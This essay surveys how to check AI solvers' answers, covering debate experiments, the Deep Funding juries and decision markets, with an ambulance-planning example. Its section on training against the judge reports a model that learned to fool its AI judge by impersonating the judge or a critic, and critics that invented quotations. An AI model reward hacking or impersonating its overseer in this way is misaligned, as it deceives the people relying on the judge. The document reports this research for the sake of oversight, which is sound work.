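Even for stable arguments, the guaranteed reward is small and the bound on Bob's work is large. With ρ = 4 and five levels of argument, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/4,096, where the largest single reward is 1. The bound on Bob's work grows with the square of the precision needed to detect such a reward, which alone contributes a factor of about 17 million. The theory is also recent and still being revised. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

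### Judges who can't see the evidence

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that researchers call it *consultancy* when a person questions one AI model and then decides whether to believe it. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, and many also test a judge who gets no help.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories with two possible answers each. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not, but software confirmed whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. In consultancy, a single model argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges gave the right answer this often:

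| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Selecting for more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. This is encouraging for a solver market, where solvers will become as persuasive as they are paid to be. Training debaters to win, instead of selecting their best arguments, raised judge accuracy by 4 points in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

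Some of the gain may have come from quotations that the judge would not otherwise have seen, rather than from argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate again beat consultancy. It clearly beat an unaided judge only when the judge lacked the source text, and giving the judge that text worked better than debate. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate slightly improved one weaker judge's results and brought another no significant gain, while the weakest judge did better alone.

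Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate if the consultant must lie half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen. Consultants persuaded the judge about equally often whether they were right or wrong. In debate, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. That is probably a good trade for a city that can ask for another answer but can't move a station once it is built.

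Human judges bring their own beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and had about half the judges start with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%. The improvement is real, but 57.6% isn't far above guessing, so one such judge's verdict is too unreliable for a high-stakes decision such as building ambulance stations. Combining judges' votes, weighted by confidence or a similar measure, may help, as the best group method reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from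 84.9% to 90.4%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could still be chance.

Rhetoric can also sway the outcome of a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 369 human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* and found that tactics such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

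### A critic who knows more than the judge

If the judge already has all the evidence, debate can help only if a debater points out something the judge would have missed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles to test when that happens. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

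Debate clearly helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, raising a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points. Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. The share of these that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected hardly changed. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

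In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the others, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge summarised the critic and checked much less for itself than it did without one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a city could cheaply test for both conditions on old plans whose faults it already knows.

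A single critique did about as well as a full debate with rebuttals. This fits the earlier example, in which a rival points out one false travel time and further argument would add little.

### Training against the judge

Of these experiments, only the 2024 self-play study trained debaters on the judge's verdicts. But solvers in a market would have every reason to learn what their judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to market conditions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. They used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

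Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its approval rose while the answers got worse.

The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and it did not decline afterward. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

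When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, so rebuttals can help when the judge is too weak to check the criticism itself. A concurrent study by Wells and co-authors also found that training against a critic improved answers, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

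Even with the stronger judge, the arrangement worked only with a limit on how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. A market could let critics attach evidence that a program can check, such as a counterexample or a disputed step of a calculation, without counting it towards the limit.

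## Checking a sample with human judges

Debates and critics help a person judge one answer, but some decisions involve thousands of judgements. Suppose a city has a fixed budget and 200 possible improvements to its ambulance service, such as a new station, a wider road or an extra weekend crew. It wants to divide the money according to what each improvement is worth. There are 19,900 pairs to compare, and a jury of paramedics and residents might get through a hundred.

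Buterin's *distilled human judgement* uses the jury's few answers to choose among solvers that have answered everything:

1. Each solver submits a weight for every improvement. The weights add up to 1, and each is the share of the money that the improvement should receive.
2. The city draws some pairs at random. For each pair, jurors decide which improvement is worth more, and how many times more.
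3. A program finds the blend of submissions that best fits the jurors' answers.
4. The city divides the money according to the blend, which also covers improvements that no juror considered.

### Scoring and blending

If the jury finds one improvement worth r times as much as another, and a submission gives them weights a and b, the submission receives a penalty of

(ln(a / b) − ln r)².

The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for all the jury's comparisons. Because the penalty uses logarithms, a ratio that is too high by a factor of two adds the same penalty as one that is too low by a factor of two.

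Suppose the jury decides that a new station is worth 4 times as much as a wider road. One solver's weights put the ratio at 2 and another's put it at 8. Both get a penalty of about 0.48, since (ln 2 − ln 4)² = (ln 8 − ln 4)² ≈ 0.48. If the program averages the two logarithms equally, the blend has a ratio of √(2 × 8) = 4 and no penalty. A blend can therefore have a lower penalty than every submission in it, at least on the pairs the jury compared.

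Each solver's share of the prize money equals its submission's share of the same blend, so these two solvers get half each. If the first solver submits the same weights again under another name, those weights still make up half of the best blend, and the two copies split half the prize money. This doesn't protect the city from altered copies, because someone who submits fifty slightly different versions has fifty chances to match the jury's quirks.

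### What a hundred answers can show

The limits of a sample are easiest to calculate for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the station is worth more than the road. A solver's true accuracy is the share of all 19,900 pairs on which it would agree with the jury, and the city sees only its accuracy on the n pairs in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far apart the two can be. With m solvers, the chance that any of them has a gap larger than ε is at most

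2m · e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, we set this to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(40m) / 2n).

With 30 solvers and 100 jury answers, ε is √(7.09 / 200), or about 19 percentage points. A solver that agrees with the jury on 80% of the sample might agree on anywhere from 61% to 99% of all pairs. To reduce the margin to five points, the city needs about 1,400 jury answers.

The total number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so a hundred answers are as informative about a million pairs as about a thousand. The number of solvers matters only a little, since the margin for a single solver is already 14 points. Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, and most gaps will be smaller, but choosing the top scorer favours solvers that were lucky on the sample. If all 30 solvers chose their answers by coin toss, the best of them would typically agree with the jury on about 60 of the 100 pairs.

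A solver can also have good average accuracy while giving one bad answer. Each improvement appears in 1% of the pairs, so if a solver inflates only the weight of a friend's road, a random sample of 100 pairs misses that road about 37% of the time. When the sample includes it, the solver usually loses only a point or two of accuracy.

This assumes that the city draws the pairs at random and that solvers can't find out which ones it drew. If jurors choose the pairs, they will probably choose projects they know, and the results won't show how solvers do on the rest. If solvers learn the jury's answers, they can copy those and write anything for the other pairs. The city could draw the pairs after submissions close, or draw them earlier and keep them secret. It also shouldn't publish scores while solvers can still change their entries, because solvers can gradually work out the jury's answers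 from repeated scores.

### The first Deep Funding jury

Deep Funding, the main trial of distilled human judgement so far, divides money among open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. Buterin committed more than $170,000 to the first of these projects. The organisers wanted a method that would scale better than a grant committee and reflect merit better than a popular vote. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta cite a funding round in which an analytics dashboard received as much as Protocol Guild, which covers all the main programs that run the Ethereum network.

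Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors cast 611 votes. Some compared 35 projects that Ethereum relies on directly, all of them important. Others compared the components those projects use, which range from vital libraries to minor scripting tools. When exactly two jurors judged the same pair, they agreed 63% of the time in the first group, where projects were similar, and 89% of the time in the second, where they varied more.

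Those figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the first is about 51% to 74%, so the jurors' choices on similar projects were barely distinguishable from random guessing. The interval for the second is about 73% to 96%.

Jurors who agree only 63% of the time may still be fairly good individually. If each juror independently picks the better project with probability q, two jurors agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 63% when q is about 75%. A solver that always picked the better project would then match a single juror's vote only about 75% of the time. A majority of three such jurors would be right 84% of the time, but only if their mistakes are independent.

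The designers had argued about whether a juror should spend ten seconds or ten minutes on a pair of projects. The median time was 2.8 minutes for similar projects and 1.3 minutes for dissimilar ones. Slower jurors didn't give clearly different answers, and because nobody knows the right answers, we can't tell whether theirs were better.

### Exaggeration, disagreement and one loud juror

By the end of the trial, the organisers had about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors. Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' app, describes what was wrong with the data in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. The median juror rated the better project 5 times as valuable as the other, but the median ratio was only 1.8 in the weights that best fitted all the comparisons. Niemerg concluded that jurors overstated differences by a factor of about three.

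I think disagreement could explain much of this gap. Niemerg also found that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project was better. Suppose 72 jurors out of 100 rate the first project 5 times as valuable as the second, and the other 28 say the reverse. Two jurors picked at random will disagree about 40% of the time. The average of their logarithms gives a ratio of

5^(0.72 − 0.28) = 5^0.44 ≈ 2.0.

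So the fitted ratio would be close to 1.8 even if all the jurors had meant exactly what they said.

There is better evidence that jurors struggle with multipliers. David Gasquez, who competed in the contest described below, analysed 407 of the comparisons. He reported in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that no juror preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but that the multipliers were inconsistent. For example, a juror might rate A three times as valuable as B and B twice as valuable as C, but A only twice as valuable as C instead of six times.

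One juror rated Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a programming tool. Combined with the other votes, this gave Solidity roughly a quarter of all the money. Squared penalties are very sensitive to such extreme answers. If the fitted ratio is 5, an answer of 999 adds (ln 999 − ln 5)² ≈ 28 to the total. An answer of 5 when the fitted ratio is 2 adds only 0.84. The program will change many weights to reduce that one large penalty. Jurors couldn't see the consequences of their answers, so we can't know whether this juror intended them.

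Gasquez tested how much each juror affected the weights by removing jurors one at a time. Removing one juror, who had made 17 comparisons (4% of the total), changed the weights by 34% on average. Removing any other juror changed them by no more than about 5%.

To limit the influence of extreme answers, Yeung and colleagues adopted the *Huber loss* for a prediction market that ran alongside the contest. It squares small errors but lets the penalty for large ones grow only in proportion to their size. The contest kept the squared penalty, so the same jury produced two different targets. The choice makes a large difference in the case of the 72 and 28 jurors:

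| Penalty | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.0 |
| Huber loss with a threshold of 1 | 3.4 |
| Absolute error | 5.0 |

None of these is obviously right, and whoever picks the formula also influences who gets the money. Gasquez's notes, *Deep Funding*, list this as an open problem. With the Huber loss, the repository for Ethereum's improvement proposals received 30% of the weight in the pilot, more than jurors thought reasonable. (A repository, or repo, is where a project keeps its code or documents.)

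A simpler remedy is to ask only which project is better. The organisers considered this but kept the multiplier because they feared the money would otherwise be spread too evenly, which would reward anyone who split one project into several repositories.

### Thirty entries and a public leaderboard

The trial contest attracted 30 entries, according to the organisers' account, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Entrants assigned weights to 45 repositories, and the organisers divided the money using the winning entry instead of a blend, which gave up the protection against copies. Yeung and colleagues acknowledged that entrants had an incentive to submit several models and collect a prize for whichever did best.

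The jury's data was also thinner than it looked. The 407 comparisons that Gasquez analysed came from 37 jurors, and the six busiest had made 28% of them. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other. If answers from the same juror have a correlation of just 0.1, then with 11 answers per juror on average, 407 answers carry about as much information as

407 / (1 + 10 × 0.1) ≈ 204

independent ones. For yes-or-no questions and 30 solvers, that would widen the margin from 9 points to 13.

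Entrants could follow their scores on a public leaderboard, but comparisons they hadn't seen decided the final ranking. An entrant called kwachunling had a neural network in the top ten on the provisional leaderboard, but it earned no points on the final one. A team called Omniacs.DAO finished sixth in the final ranking after deliberately fitting its entry to the public leaderboard. It treated the leaderboard as the only fairly stable information in a contest whose data, jurors and scoring rules kept changing. Fitting a leaderboard can teach a solver something about the jury's taste, but it makes the leaderboard score a poor estimate of how well the solver will do on other questions.

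Sophisticated methods gained little from so few comparisons. Gasquez had nine language models compare the repositories 612 times and held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any jury data. Adding the jury's comparisons didn't improve the score. Gasquez estimated that simply choosing the weights with the smallest penalty on the released data would also have earned a top-three place.

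The organisers had promised to divide every juror's answers between the released data and the hidden test in the same proportions, but a team from Bhutan that joined five hours before the deadline noticed that one juror's were split eight to two and another's about evenly. The team argued that a credibly neutral contest shouldn't leave people wondering whether someone had arranged this, though it accused no one. The organisers could have prevented the doubt by publishing the splitting program beforehand, along with a commitment to a random seed that they would reveal afterwards.

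Solvers did better in a related contest with more data. In spring 2025, they had 36 hours to predict how Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source projects, would distribute $1.5 million in one of its grant rounds. The best of the 11 entries had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing, according to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*. The result suggests that solvers can imitate a way of allocating money, whether or not the original allocation was good. Gitcoin's organisers proposed keeping such predictions as a fallback in case fake accounts distort a round, but they had no rule yet to stop whoever runs the round from picking whichever allocation favours their friends.

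### Betting on the jury

The organisers used the same jury data to settle a trial market, in which people bet on how the jury would value each repository. A repository's token pays out its final weight, calculated from the jury's comparisons. If that weight is 5%, the token pays 5 cents, so someone who bought it at 3 cents makes a profit of 2 cents.

Yeung and colleagues preferred a market to a contest because traders can bet on only the projects they know, submitting the same prediction under several names earns nothing extra, and new rounds can start automatically. They also thought a market might correct the jury's biases. If traders don't know who the jurors are, they can't predict individual preferences, so their best guess is the project's true value.

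That works for individual quirks but not for tastes shared by most potential jurors. An entrant in a later contest, i-anasop, found that the jury gave its highest ratings to programs that run the network and to technical specifications, and only moderate ratings to libraries that many other projects depend on. A trader who knows this will bet on the jury's taste, whoever the jurors are.

Traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three had a small loss. The organisers supplied about $44,000 in *liquidity*, money that lets people trade even when nobody wants the other side of the bet, and got about $38,000 back. They regard the $6,000 loss as what they paid for the information, assuming that trading moved prices closer to the jury's weights. Comparing the opening and closing prices with those weights would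 test this, but their account doesn't include the comparison.

The amount of liquidity also affects the result, because trades hardly move prices when there is too much and move them wildly when there is too little. The organisers consider this the main flaw in the current design, since the money they put in shouldn't influence which projects get funded. They suggest exploring a formula that adjusts to the amount of trading.

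### $350,000 for 98 repositories

The next round, part of Gitcoin Grants 24 (GG24), used the market to divide $350,000. The organisers kept 44 repositories from the trial and collected 201 candidates. They used the winning trial model to select 80 of these, then removed inactive projects and those that described themselves as apps, which left 53. They added Deep Funding's own repository, bringing the total to 98. They also used the winning model to set the market's opening prices.

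There are three markets because each project shares its money with the software it depends on. A project with a weight of 0.1 is allocated $35,000. A second market estimates its *originality*, the share of credit due to its own work. If that is 80%, the project keeps $28,000, and a third market divides the remaining $7,000 among its dependencies.

The organisers argue that manipulation makes the market stronger. If a project buys its own originality tokens until the price reaches $1, and the jury later puts its originality at 80%, each token pays only 80 cents. The project loses money, and the traders who bet against it make a profit.

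But the price also determines the project's grant. In this example, pushing originality from 80% to 100% lets the project keep another $7,000. If the price rises steadily from 80 cents to $1, the project pays an average of 90 cents per token and loses 10 cents on each. The manipulation is profitable if it takes fewer than 70,000 tokens, which would cost $63,000. When the organisers wrote their account, model builders had placed only $1,500 in trades across the whole round. With so little trading, manipulation could be cheap, though more traders would make it expensive. Gasquez also warned that a project could buy at the last minute, leaving others little time to respond.

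Gitcoin's *About This Round* allows an evaluator's judgement to override the market if organisers suspect manipulation or prices are too volatile. This protects the money, but it also gives people the kind of discretion that the mechanism was meant to limit.

At the time of that account, the organisers had about 500 evaluations from 50 people. They planned to publish the evaluations, pay the traders and settle the allocations after Gitcoin's next set of rounds. The final allocations do not appear to be public as of early December 2026.

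### When the answers leak

Gitcoin ran another contest alongside the GG24 market, partly to find good model builders and give them money to trade with. Once the sample was no longer secret, an entrant could top the leaderboard by copying it. An entrant called Achankun had spent three months reducing a model's error from 0.43 to 0.26. On 3 June 2026, the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. Achankun's entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* copied those 50 weights, gave the other 48 repositories almost nothing, and took first place with an error of almost zero.

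If the organisers had used these weights to divide the $350,000, those 48 repositories would have shared less than a tenth of a cent. The entry with these weights ignored half the projects, yet it ranked above the third-place entry by wizofoz09, who also preserved the published weights but made a serious attempt to estimate the missing ones.

Other entrants learned from the scores more gradually. In the same thread, collinsaondongu described lowering one setting step by step because each change improved the result. Omniacs.DAO had ChatGPT and Grok use the leaderboard as feedback. The organisers held back some of the jury's data for the final ranking, which should expose entries that only copied the public part. The contest closed on 19 June 2026, and the final ranking was not yet out when wizofoz09 described their entry.

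A contest could keep the benefits of feedback by releasing a batch of jury answers for practice, then scoring entries once on fresh pairs. If entrants need a leaderboard, the organisers could round the scores heavily and give each entrant only a few, far fewer than the 62 submissions Achankun made.

### Finding jurors

Niemerg launched the new jurors' app, Verdict, in December 2025. Anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for an Ethereum account, could take part. Buterin shared the announcement and many people visited. But after about three months, only about 20 of the roughly 50 jurors who had logged in had completed the full set of questions. The trial had attracted about 45 jurors, though over a longer period and with a lot of personal persuasion.

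Some of the difficulty came from the app. Logging in could take ten seconds, and several jurors felt they had to know all 98 repositories before choosing which to judge. Niemerg let them pick three favourites and then gave them seven random repositories, any of which they could swap for another. This was deliberate, because the top projects receive most of the money and need the most accurate weights. But it means the comparisons aren't a random sample, so accuracy on them doesn't generalize to all 98 projects. Random sampling with more draws from the top group would also have focused on the top projects, without this problem as long as the scoring corrected for the extra draws.

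Niemerg thinks the main obstacle was motivation. Most of the data came from people whom Devansh Mehta, one of the organisers, had asked personally. Nearly all the judgements on dependencies came from sessions in which Mehta met or called a project's maintainers. These sessions produced the best data but won't scale.

Niemerg's remedy is to withhold a project's money until someone connected with it has completed the evaluation. This would bring in 98 people who know the field, and it's fair to ask those who benefit to contribute. But they would have a stake in the result, especially if they assess their own project's originality. It would be safer for them to compare only other people's projects, since those comparisons have little effect on their own share.

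Another option is to pay jurors. Yeung and colleagues suggested using deposits forfeited by people whose proposed projects rank too low. Gasquez's notes propose giving jurors public reputations, but this conflicts with the plan to hide jurors from traders. Revealing their names after the market closes might make both possible.

### Who decides which judgements count

In the GG24 round, a committee of three reads the evaluations and selects those with strong reasons, and only these settle the market. The organisers opened the jury to the public, so they need some way to exclude careless answers. They call the committee a stopgap, acknowledge that it has significant power and have asked for ideas on how to design it.

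The three members are Mehta, who helps run the round, and Conor Svenson and Andrew Coathup of the Dev Tools Guild, whose projects were among those in the trial. Nothing suggests that they have acted unfairly, but with so few evaluations, rejecting a handful could noticeably change a project's weight and the traders' profits. A neutral mechanism should let outsiders check whether the rejections are fair. The committee could publish its criteria in advance, give a reason for every rejection and show what the weights would have been if it had accepted every evaluation. The organisers already plan to track the share of evaluations it accepts.

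### Jurors who see an AI's answer first

Few people know all 98 repositories well, so Verdict shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project. Jurors liked the summaries more than any other feature, and some judged projects they would otherwise have skipped. Next to each comparison, the app shows which project an AI model would choose, by what factor and why. Niemerg intended this as a reference point that jurors could accept or reject.

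The recommendations come from weights that Gasquez had made. Niemerg first tried to simulate the most active jurors, but the simulations tended to pick whichever project came first and to answer "5 times" regardless. So Niemerg gave a language model Gasquez's weights for each pair and told it to disagree with them less than 10% of the time. The summaries also took into account each project's rank in those weights.

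Gasquez then competed in the GG24 contest, which scored entries by how closely they matched the jury. If jurors follow the recommendations, an entry that resembles Gasquez's weights will score better without being more accurate. Suppose such an entry would normally agree with jurors on 63% of pairs. If they simply accept the recommendation on 40% of pairs and judge the rest for themselves, agreement rises to

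0.4 + 0.6 × 0.63 ≈ 78%.

Niemerg disclosed where the weights came from and invited other model builders to contribute recommendations, but nobody did. Niemerg had also entered the trial contest, where the judges awarded the entry a special $500 prize for its ideas. The field is so small that the people who understand the problem best tend to build models, advise and compete at the same time.

The overlap is greater for dependencies. Niemerg used an AI agent to reduce 13,099 possible dependencies to 5,314 and another process to assign their weights. The organisers used these weights as the market's opening prices, and Verdict also shows them to maintainers, who correct perhaps four to seven entries in a list. This is much easier than comparing 70 dependencies from scratch, and several maintainers said the AI had correctly identified the most important few. But if neither traders nor maintainers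 change a weight, the market and the jury will agree on it even if it is wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that it is right.

Anas, a solver in the dependency contest, expected most jurors to edit only a few of the pre-filled weights, and so used those weights as the strongest guide to what the jury would decide.

The organisers could keep the summaries and still measure how much the recommendations influence jurors. Verdict could record each juror's own answer before revealing the AI's, or hide the recommendation on a random half of the comparisons. If jurors agree with the AI much more often when they can see its answer, the organisers should pick the winning solvers using only the comparisons jurors made without seeing it.

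## Checking by waiting for the outcome

A jury can judge which stations sound most useful, but it can't know how quickly ambulances will arrive. The city can find out by building the stations, timing the calls and comparing the times with what a solver predicted. A persuasive argument doesn't affect this check. But the city gets the result a year or more after the decision, and learns only about the stations it built.

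### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a solver gives a probability q that ambulances will reach at least 90% of calls within eight minutes in the first year. After the year, let y be 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't, and give the solver a penalty of (q − y)². If the solver believes that the chance is p, the penalty it expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p, so the solver does best by stating its real belief. A formula with this property is a *proper scoring rule*.

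A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was right. If the solver gave the city a 70% chance of meeting its target and the city missed it, the forecast may still have been right. Over many forecasts, though, events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time.

A *prediction market* produces forecasts by letting people trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 70 cents works roughly as a forecast of 70%, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher expects to profit by buying. Fortune (2026) reported on a study of Kalshi, an American prediction market, by Diercks, Katz and Wright. For every Federal Reserve interest-rate decision from 2022 to June 2025, the outcome that traders considered most likely the day before was the one that happened. That is a good record, but it covers only about 28 decisions, and the Federal Reserve usually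 signals its decisions in advance. A method that was wrong 10% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 28 right. Markets on influenza and measles did worse than standard statistical forecasts, partly because few people traded in them.

### Letting prices decide

The economist Robin Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, proposed a form of government, *futarchy*, that turns such forecasts into decisions. Voters choose a measure of success, and their elected representatives oversee its measurement. Traders bet on what the measure will be under each policy, and the government adopts the policy with the better price. (Deep Funding's market was different in that a jury's opinions settled it, not a measured result.)

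For the ambulance stations, the measure could be the share of calls that ambulances reach within eight minutes in the first year. The city opens one market for the plan A, C, E and another for the plan B, D, F. A contract pays $1 times the measured share, so it pays 90 cents if the share is 90%. If the city doesn't build a plan, it cancels the trades in that plan's market and refunds the traders.

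| | A, C, E | B, D, F |
|---|---|---|
| Price when the city decides | 86 cents | 81 cents |
| City's decision | Build | Don't build |
| Cost of 100 contracts | $86 | $81 |
| Share of calls reached in time | 90% | Never measured |
| Payment to the holder | $90 | $81 (refund) |

The holder of A, C, E makes a profit of $4, and the holder of B, D, F breaks even. The city doesn't have to wait a year before deciding, because the prices already reflect the traders' best guesses about that year. The later measurement gives traders a reason to guess carefully.

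But it gives them that reason only for the plan they expect the city to build. No trader would lose money if the forecast of 81% for B, D, F were badly wrong.

### How to profit by steering the choice

Suppose the market pays each trader $100,000 times the amount by which they reduce the forecast's squared penalty. The price of A, C, E is 85 cents, which is accurate. The price of B, D, F is 60 cents, but one trader has studied the roads and knows that it should be 80.

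An honest trader would raise B, D, F to 80 cents. The city would still build A, C, E, cancel the other market and pay the trader nothing. A dishonest trader would do the same and also lower A, C, E from 85 cents to 79. The city would then build B, D, F, and the trader would expect to earn

$100,000 × (0.80 − 0.60)² = $4,000.

Whoever made the false forecast loses nothing, because the city cancels the market it was in. The city ends up reaching 80% of calls in time instead of 85%.

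A rival who knows the true figure could raise the prices of A, C and E back to 85 cents and expect to earn $360 at the first trader's expense. So the trick works best for whoever trades last, or for someone who knows more than everyone else.

A single adviser can use a similar trick. Suppose one plan has a 70% chance of meeting the city's target and another has a 5% chance. The expected penalty for an honest forecast is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first plan and 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, for the second. An adviser rewarded for accuracy will claim that the first plan has no chance, so that the city picks the second, which is almost certain to fail and therefore easier to predict.

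Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the scoring formula can't solve this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no rule that treats all options alike can guarantee honest advice. Seeing only the chosen option's result also makes it hard to tell who is competent. For one two-option version of the problem, *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that no score based on that result alone can reliably separate a better-informed agent from a worse-informed one.

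### Taking every option some of the time

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and co-authors found that honest forecasting becomes possible again if the decision-maker takes *every* option with some positive probability. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) gives the rule, which is to divide the usual score by the probability of the option taken. If the city takes an option with probability φ and its usual score would be S, the forecaster expects

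φ × (S / φ) = S.

The φ cancels, so a forecaster gains nothing by making an option more or less likely.

In the example, the city could instead build the higher-priced plan 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. The honest trader who raises B, D and F to 80 cents would then have a 5% chance of an average payment of $80,000, for an expected value of $4,000. Lowering A, C and E to 79 cents doesn't increase that amount and adds an expected loss of $360, so the trader earns more on average by being honest.

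The drawback is that one time in twenty, the city builds the plan it believes is worse. That may be acceptable if the choice is between 80% and 85%. But suppose one option is to leave two districts without ambulances for a year, and the city expects 50 people to die as a result. Choosing that option 1% of the time would cause an average of half a death per decision.

Lowering the probability of taking a dangerous option reduces the expected harm, but it also weakens the incentive to forecast that option well. If the city takes the option once in a million decisions and can afford to pay a trader at most $1 million, even a perfect forecast has an expected payout of at most $1, so nobody will do much research. Traders also have to believe that the city would go through with it. The city could rule out dangerous options before trading starts, but then it has to judge the danger by some other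 means, and it will never learn from the market whether it judged correctly.

For decisions about whether to make a change, Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have accepted. Occasionally keeping the status quo is usually less harmful than occasionally making a change that looks bad. The random rejections improve forecasts of what happens without the change, but forecasts of what happens with it may still be biased. One reader asked whether the market would also have to settle only on the random rejections. That seems right, because ordinary rejections would still reflect whatever led to them.

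Sometimes the city can observe something about both plans before it chooses. It could park ambulances at all six sites for a month and use the response times to score forecasts for either plan. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists such early or substitute outcomes among its remedies. They are useful only to the extent that they predict the real outcome, and response times from a quiet month in spring may be a poor guide to those over a full year that includes winter traffic.

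Another remedy on that list, from *Joint Scoring Rules*, is to make at least two forecasters compete for a fixed total score. The decision-maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast and picks the option that looks best. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the city towards certain failure, because its rival can predict that failure just as easily. If the rival understates the good plan, a forecaster gains by describing it accurately. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that the decision-maker picks the best option in every equilibrium. The remedy would fail if two forecasters had the same owner, since their combined score is the same whatever they say.

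### Paying an adviser a share of the result

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a simpler arrangement in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020). One adviser recommends an option and forecasts its result, and the decision-maker always follows the recommendation. They found that a payment rule makes the adviser recommend the best option and forecast its average result honestly only if, roughly, the adviser's pay rises in proportion to the decision-maker's result.

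If m is the forecast and v the actual result, the rules have the form

pay = f(m) × (v − m) + F(m),

where f is positive and increases with m, and F is the running total (the integral) of f. After the adviser has named m, the pay is a straight line in v. It is as if the adviser had bought shares in the project, with a higher forecast buying more shares at a higher price.

The simplest case has f(m) = m, which makes the pay mv − m²/2. Suppose the city multiplies this by $100,000, and the adviser knows that A, C, E would reach 85% of calls on average and B, D, F would reach 80%. The adviser expects:

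- $36,125 for recommending A, C, E and forecasting 85%
- $35,625 for recommending A, C, E and exaggerating to 95%
- $32,000 for recommending B, D, F and forecasting 80%

The payment must rise in a straight line with the share of calls reached, because any curve or step lets the adviser profit from the spread of results, when the city cares about the average. For example, the city might pay a bonus for reaching more than 85% of calls. A plan that always reaches 84% would never earn it, while a plan that reaches 90% half the time and 60% the other half would earn it half the time, despite averaging only 75%.

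Paying the adviser a share of the result doesn't always produce good advice. The adviser in the example gains $4,125 by recommending the better plan, so an adviser who owns site D and would make $5,000 by selling it will still recommend B, D, F. The city can offer a larger share, but for a decision worth billions even a small share is expensive. The payment also depends only on what the city measures, so an adviser paid on the first year's figures has no reason to mention that the sites may flood later.

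### Correlation and effect

Even if every trader is honest, the prices may not show what the choice would *cause*. Suppose the mayor privately knows next year's budget. In a good year, the city can afford enough crews to reach 90% of calls under either plan, and the mayor will pick A, C, E, whose land looks better but costs more. In a bad year, crews will reach 70% of calls under either plan, and the mayor will pick B, D, F. Well-informed traders will therefore price A, C, E at 90 cents and B, D, F at 70. Both prices are correct, even though the choice of plan doesn't affect how many calls the ambulances reach.

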